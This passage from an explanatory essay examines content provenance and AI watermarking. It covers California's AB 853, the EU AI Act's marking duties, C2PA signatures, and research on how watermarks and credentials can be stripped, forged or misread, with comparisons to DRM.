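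Preserving anonymity is also the main difficulty with having publishers, rather than devices, sign pictures. Apple argues that photographers in conflict zones should not have to identify themselves to prove that a picture is real. A newspaper could sign for an anonymous photographer, much as it vouches for other confidential sources. A witness without a newspaper to sign for them would have to sign under a known identity or rely on a device whose key they can't control.

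### California's AB 853

Manufacturers have so far chosen whether to sign photos, but California is about to make part of the system compulsory through AB 853. While the legislature was considering the bill, Muffett's *Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn’t work* called a draft of it mandatory DRM. He supported using provenance records to prove that pictures are authentic, but objected to forbidding platforms from removing the records.

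Muffett used the messaging app Signal as an example. Signal shrinks pictures to send them faster, which invalidates their Content Credentials. He thought such an app would have to register with C2PA and obtain secret keys to sign the smaller version. Because Signal encrypts messages from end to end, its servers can't see the pictures, so the app would have to sign them on users' phones. Signal would then have to hide the keys from its users and stop modified versions of its open-source app from misusing them, which is the problem Low Entropy described for editing programs.

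The draft did not mention registration or signing keys. Muffett inferred them from the ban on removing records, which had no exception for cases where keeping a record was impractical. Late amendments then narrowed the bill and dropped several duties, according to a Senate analysis, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The governor approved the final text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), in October 2025.

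| | Draft that Muffett criticized | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Services with over 2 million monthly users that must comply | Social media, content sharing, all messaging, advertising networks, search engines and web browsers | Social media, file sharing, search engines, and messaging services that let a user send content to more than 100 people at once |
| Removing provenance data that don't identify a user | Platforms must not do it | Platforms must not do it knowingly, as far as this is technically feasible and the data follow a widely adopted standard |
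| Keeping provenance data that identify a user | Platforms must not do it | No such ban |

The platform rules take effect on January 1, 2027. Platforms will also have to look for provenance data, tell users when they find it, and let users inspect it. The changes address much of Muffett's objection. Signal could still fall under the law if it lets users send pictures to more than 100 people at once, but it could argue that preserving valid records in an encrypted app isn't technically feasible. The scope of that feasibility exception is uncertain, and violations cost $5,000 each, with each day counted as a separate violation.

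The law's requirements for camera and phone makers cover only devices first produced for sale in California from 2028 on. These devices must add a hidden record by default, but manufacturers must let users choose whether to include it. The record gives the manufacturer, device model, date and time, but need not identify the owner. The law doesn't require manufacturers to lock their devices. Pressure to do so is more likely to come from the technical standards they follow, since C2PA gives higher security ratings to products that protect their keys better.

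AB 853 places no duties on ordinary users. They may delete the provenance record from a photo or modify their own camera, so the law has no equivalent of the anti-circumvention rules that protected DVDs. The closest it comes is a rule that, from 2027, websites offering AI models for download may not knowingly supply one that fails to add the marks California requires. Like the ban on DVD-copying tools, this rule targets suppliers rather than users, and it could limit which open models people can obtain. It is unclear how the rule applies to models from small developers, who are exempt from the marking duty.

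Copyright owners worried that AB 853 would encourage piracy, since a platform can comply by letting users download a picture or video together with its provenance record. In April 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) proposed letting users download only the record, in a format that they could not easily attach to unrelated content. That would protect the record against misuse by the person who downloads it, which resembles DRM on a small scale.

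Another California bill, A.B. 2047, would go much further, though it concerns 3D printers rather than cameras. It would require printers to run software that blocks the printing of gun parts, and it would make disabling that software a misdemeanor for owners. EFF's *The Dangers of California’s Legislation to Censor 3D Printing* (2026) compares A.B. 2047 with DRM and argues that the bill would effectively criminalize open-source printer software, let manufacturers tie customers to their own parts and supplies, and fail to stop people determined to print guns.

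By late June the State Assembly had passed an amended version of the bill. According to EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026), it let owners use open-source software only if the software included the required blocking, an exception EFF called ineffective. A similar rule for photography would let people modify an editing program only if it still recorded every change. AB 853 has no such rule.

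## The case for marks that can be broken

Defenders of marking concede that some people will strip watermarks and forge credentials, but they argue that marking is an easier task than DRM. The lock on a film has to hold against every customer who wants a copy, while a mark can be useful if most people leave it in place and readers know its limits.

### Who wants to keep the mark

A news photographer has no reason to delete a signature that helps show a picture is real, whereas a DVD buyer may gain by breaking the encryption. For this reason, EFF called signed camera images "more workable" than AI watermarks, in an essay predicting that the watermarks will fail. It still thought the scheme "fiendishly complicated", because every program that edits a photo has to preserve the chain of records.

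Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, argues that governments and researchers should concentrate on signing real recordings. Removing an AI watermark may let a fake pass as real, while removing a camera's signature only leaves a real picture without proof, like the many pictures that never had any. Marking AI output also works only if nearly every provider takes part, and anyone can run an open model without a watermark. Camera and microphone makers are fewer and easier to regulate. Kherraz proposes that they put a signing chip right behind the sensor, and that AI watermarking research focus mainly on text, which doesn't come from a sensor.

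Kherraz's precedent is DRM. Makers of Blu-ray players must license their decryption keys and follow security rules, and the licensing body can lock a hacked player out of future discs. He takes this as evidence that a whole industry can adopt such a system, and the precedent does support that. A camera signature also doesn't have to keep copies from leaking, which is where DRM failed. But he wants the chip's design to be proprietary and available only under license, which would give manufacturers the kind of control that Low Entropy warned about.

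The incentive argument has two limits. It doesn't cover credentials that disclose an AI origin, since a person passing off an AI picture as a photo wants to remove the credential. Forgers also have more reason to fake signatures if people value them.

### Informing people who have nothing to hide

The defense of AI watermarks relies on most people not bothering to remove them. Edwards (2026), an internet-law scholar, makes this case in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, in response to a tool for removing Claude's text watermark. She expects the unscrupulous to evade marks and most other people to leave them alone, because few look for removal software. She thinks marks will probably stay effective in ordinary consumer and commercial use, but offers no data for this prediction. She also doubts the value of labeling duties in general and calls the history of mandatory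 spam labels "hopeless".

The tool's developer, Guillaume Meyer, said he objected to how Claude marks text. Other users complained that the watermark also appears in writing Claude only helped with, and some novelists feared for their reputations. Edwards replies that the law is meant to alert readers that AI may have been involved, not to identify the author. She compares a watermark to a car's registration, which identifies the keeper but not the driver.

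According to Edwards, Meyer has not breached the EU's AI Act, because the Act's marking duties apply to AI providers, not to people who publish removal tools. The Act therefore has no equivalent of the ban that the film studios used against Eric Corley. Anthropic might have a claim under its terms of service, but Edwards doubts that the company would want the bad publicity.

C2PA also claims only that its credentials record where a file came from. It calls them "not a cure-all for misinformation" and expects people to use them alongside fact-checking and forensic tools. A genuine photo of a staged scene can carry a valid credential. This limited claim is a fair answer to critics who complain that credentials don't prove truth, but it leaves open whether C2PA's records of origin are reliable.

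### Combining three methods

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, examined whether combining several methods could make up for the weaknesses of each. They found no foolproof method and expect advanced attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat every method. They work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, and one of them, Paul England, also co-wrote the 2002 darknet paper.

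They combined credentials and watermarks with fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a picture's general appearance, so a slightly edited copy usually produces the same code. A company stores the codes in a database and searches it for matches. Nothing has to be added to the picture, but two different pictures can share a fingerprint.

The team considered media that an AI system creates and signs on a secure server. Each file has a credential attached, a watermark that points to a stored copy of the credential, and a fingerprint in the database. Allowing for attacks and errors, they listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get. Only 20 of them justify high confidence, and those 20 reduce to two situations:

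- The file still carries a valid credential, and the hash in the credential matches the file.
- The watermark leads to a stored credential, and the hash in that credential matches the file.

A fingerprint match alone never justifies high confidence. The 20 out of 60 figure is a count of possible cases, not a success rate. Most files today have no credential to find.

The watermark also helps mainly when a platform deletes the credential but leaves the image data alone. If the platform also shrinks the picture, the hash no longer matches, and the watermark provides only a low-confidence lead. Young and colleagues suggest reserving such leads for forensic investigators, because the public might trust them too much.

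### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act adopts the defenders' modest standard. Providers must make AI output "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be reliable, survive changes to the content and work with other systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content. A text watermark that disappears when someone rewrites the text can therefore be lawful, and Edwards doesn't think Meyer's tool puts Anthropic in breach.

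California's AI Transparency Act sounds stricter because it requires AI providers to add marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", though again only as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues say that current technology can't produce such marks, since sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible watermarks.

The EU duty began on August 2, 2026, for new systems. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

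A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission published it on June 10 and judged it adequate on July 8, according to MLGTS's *European Commission confirms the Code of Practice as an appropriate instrument*. Companies that sign can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while others must show national authorities that their own methods are good enough. The code calls for signatories to prepare for plausible attacks, for example by limiting how often someone can query a detector, but doesn't require them to withstand every attack.

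The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that 82 had signed the section for AI providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The section for organizations that publish AI content, which must visibly label deepfakes, had 152 signatories. The signatures show that companies accept the duty, but they don't show whether the marks work. Common standards for marking and detection were still unfinished in December, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

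The French AI company Mistral introduced its marking on the day the grace period ended. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* describes a text watermark and C2PA credentials for files. Both are always on in Mistral's own application, Vibe. They are off by default for customers who use its models through the API (the interface for other companies' software) or its developer platform, Studio. Mistral explains that these customers may want to add their own marks. Anthropic, by contrast, marks output from its API too. Mistral also offers a public page for checking content, which helps ordinary readers but gives attackers the feedback that EFF warned about. Mistral acknowledges that its watermark detector produces both false positives and false negatives, and that it may flag a whole document when AI wrote only part of it.

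### Does one break defeat everything?

The darknet argument was that one unlocked copy of a film could supply everyone who wanted it. How far this applies to marks depends on what the attacker breaks.

| Break | What the attacker achieves | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaks an unlocked film | Everyone can download that film | The locks on films that nobody has leaked yet |
| Someone strips the mark from one image | That image spreads without its mark | The marks on all other images |
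| A developer shares a removal tool | Anyone who runs the tool may be able to remove that type of mark | The marks on content from people who don't run it |
| A forger obtains a trusted signing key | The forger can sign any number of fakes | Signatures made with other keys |

One leaked copy of a film can serve everyone who wants to watch it, but students who cheat need different essays, so each of them has to remove a watermark. The darknet argument is therefore a weak objection to marks meant to discourage everyday misuse. It is much stronger for a fake news photo, because one person can strip the mark and millions can then share the unmarked copy.

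Like DeCSS, a shared removal tool requires no skill to use. But people who downloaded films never had to run DeCSS themselves, while anyone who wants to hide their use of AI has to run the removal tool or find someone who will. That step matters less as the tools get easier to use. If a popular writing app removed watermarks automatically, Edwards's prediction would look much weaker. The AI provider could switch to a new watermark, but the old one could still be removed from text already marked with it.

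Stealing a signing key is the closest parallel to stealing a DVD player key. Kherraz describes the trade-off for camera makers. If many cameras share a key, nobody can use it to identify a photographer, but one theft casts doubt on all of those cameras' pictures. A unique key for each camera limits the damage but lets people link the camera's pictures to each other. Kherraz prefers giving each camera several keys of its own, and Google's Pixel 10 goes further by using a new key for every photo. In each case, the software that checks signatures has to be notified when a key is compromised and stop accepting it.

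### Do signatures hold?

Checking software doesn't always do that. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) studied C2PA's specifications, several checking tools and the program that certifies products. The team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, included a researcher from the US National Security Agency. Using formal methods, they described C2PA's core protocols mathematically and analyzed what an attacker could make them do.

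C2PA claims that conforming tools can detect tampering with a credential and with the protected parts of a file. Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that it achieves neither goal. The cryptography itself is well tested, and the failures come from how C2PA's rules use it:

- Checking whether an issuer has revoked a certificate is optional. After Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Adobe's checking tool later still reported the signature as valid. Another certified tool called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
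- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp, which shows when someone signed the file, without the tools noticing.
- Some parts of a file may be left unprotected. The team changed the location recorded in a Pixel 10 Pro photo, and a certified tool displayed the false location without a warning.
- Credentials can expire. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

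Some of these weaknesses result from attempts to protect privacy. C2PA made revocation checks optional for that reason, and left location data unprotected so that people could remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that other designs would protect both privacy and security. For example, verification software could download a list of revoked certificates instead of asking the issuer about a particular one, but C2PA forbids such lists.

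C2PA's version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the team's suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining concerns. The team advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Better rules could fix most of these flaws, unlike the limits in the impossibility theorem for watermarks. The slow response to the revocation problem is more worrying, because revocation is the main remedy for a stolen key.

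Young and colleagues agree with part of Low Entropy's diagnosis. The administrators of a cloud service want its signing system to work properly, but the owner of a PC can usually alter any program on it. They consider phones easier to secure than PCs, but they think an ordinary offline camera without secure hardware can't produce high-confidence results. Better signatures may therefore require more of the device control that critics oppose.

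Even a perfectly secure camera will sign a photo of a screen, which is the camera's version of the analog hole. In *Chimera*, Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could catch such photos. They assumed that the camera's signing hardware was trustworthy and that a defender would use some detectors for AI images and others for photos of screens. They displayed AI-generated pictures of cats, horses and churches, mainly on a MacBook, and photographed them with an iPhone 12. They then repeated the test with pictures adjusted for that screen and camera.

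Three screen-photo detectors recognized 81% to 96% of the unadjusted fakes, but only about 5% to 47% of the adjusted ones. The adjustments raised the share of fakes that got past both kinds of detectors from under 1% to at most about 14%. But the screen-photo detectors also wrongly flagged 8% to 17% of real pictures, which would be a serious problem for a news agency that receives thousands of genuine photos. The test used an older image generator, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. Kherraz suggests having cameras also record depth, since a screen is flat and most real scenes are not.

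### Do fallible marks mislead people?

Some attacks exploit how people interpret marks that are working as designed. Young and colleagues call an attack a "reversal" if it makes real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In one example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail. The new credential accurately records the use of AI, but if a social network reduces that record to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss the whole picture. Young and colleagues recommend showing which area changed, with a small copy of the original where possible, so viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

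A credential can also mislead by leaving something out. For *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 AI images and gave each a watermark identifying it as synthetic. They signed copies with a credential that listed only an edit in a photo program. C2PA's rules don't require signers to disclose an AI origin, so the credentials were technically valid. A public checking site displayed one of these images as edited by a person, with no mention of AI, though it warned that it didn't recognize the issuer because the team had signed with its own research certificate.

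The watermark and the credential thus contradicted each other, but the site checked only the credential. Nemecek and colleagues wrote a simple test that reads both and reports any conflict. It correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including some that the team had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The score was perfect partly because the watermark was unusually durable. If it had not survived, only the misleading credential would have remained. It also helped that the team controlled both the marking and the detection, whereas a public checker would need access to many AI companies' detectors.

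This result shows a gap in Microsoft's procedure for combining methods, which skips the watermark check when a file has a valid credential. Skipping the check is reasonable for files that Microsoft created and signed, because it knows how they were made. But when others sign the files, the procedure would miss the kind that Nemecek and colleagues produced.

People may also read too much into a missing mark. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a credential as evidence of provenance "when present and silent when absent". A missing AI watermark can be evidence that a picture is not AI-generated, but that evidence is weakest where deception is most likely. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and that 150 of those still carry a detectable watermark. Of the 850 unmarked pictures, 50 are AI-generated, so a missing watermark lowers the chance that a picture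 is synthetic from 20% to about 6%. If the pictures instead come from people with a motive to deceive, and only 20 of the 200 AI pictures keep their watermark, a missing watermark lowers that chance only to about 18%.

Edwards expects lawyers to argue that a missing mark means whatever suits their clients. She also worries that platforms might automatically treat marked or unmarked content as suspect. She cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which found that no major platform was yet filtering content by its watermarks.

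Young and colleagues used only hypothetical attacks to address how often people draw the wrong conclusion, a question that needs empirical evidence. They call for research on how people understand labels and how they respond when only some media has provenance. They think viewers may grow more skeptical of unsigned media as credentials become common, an outcome Gillmor and Stanley feared.
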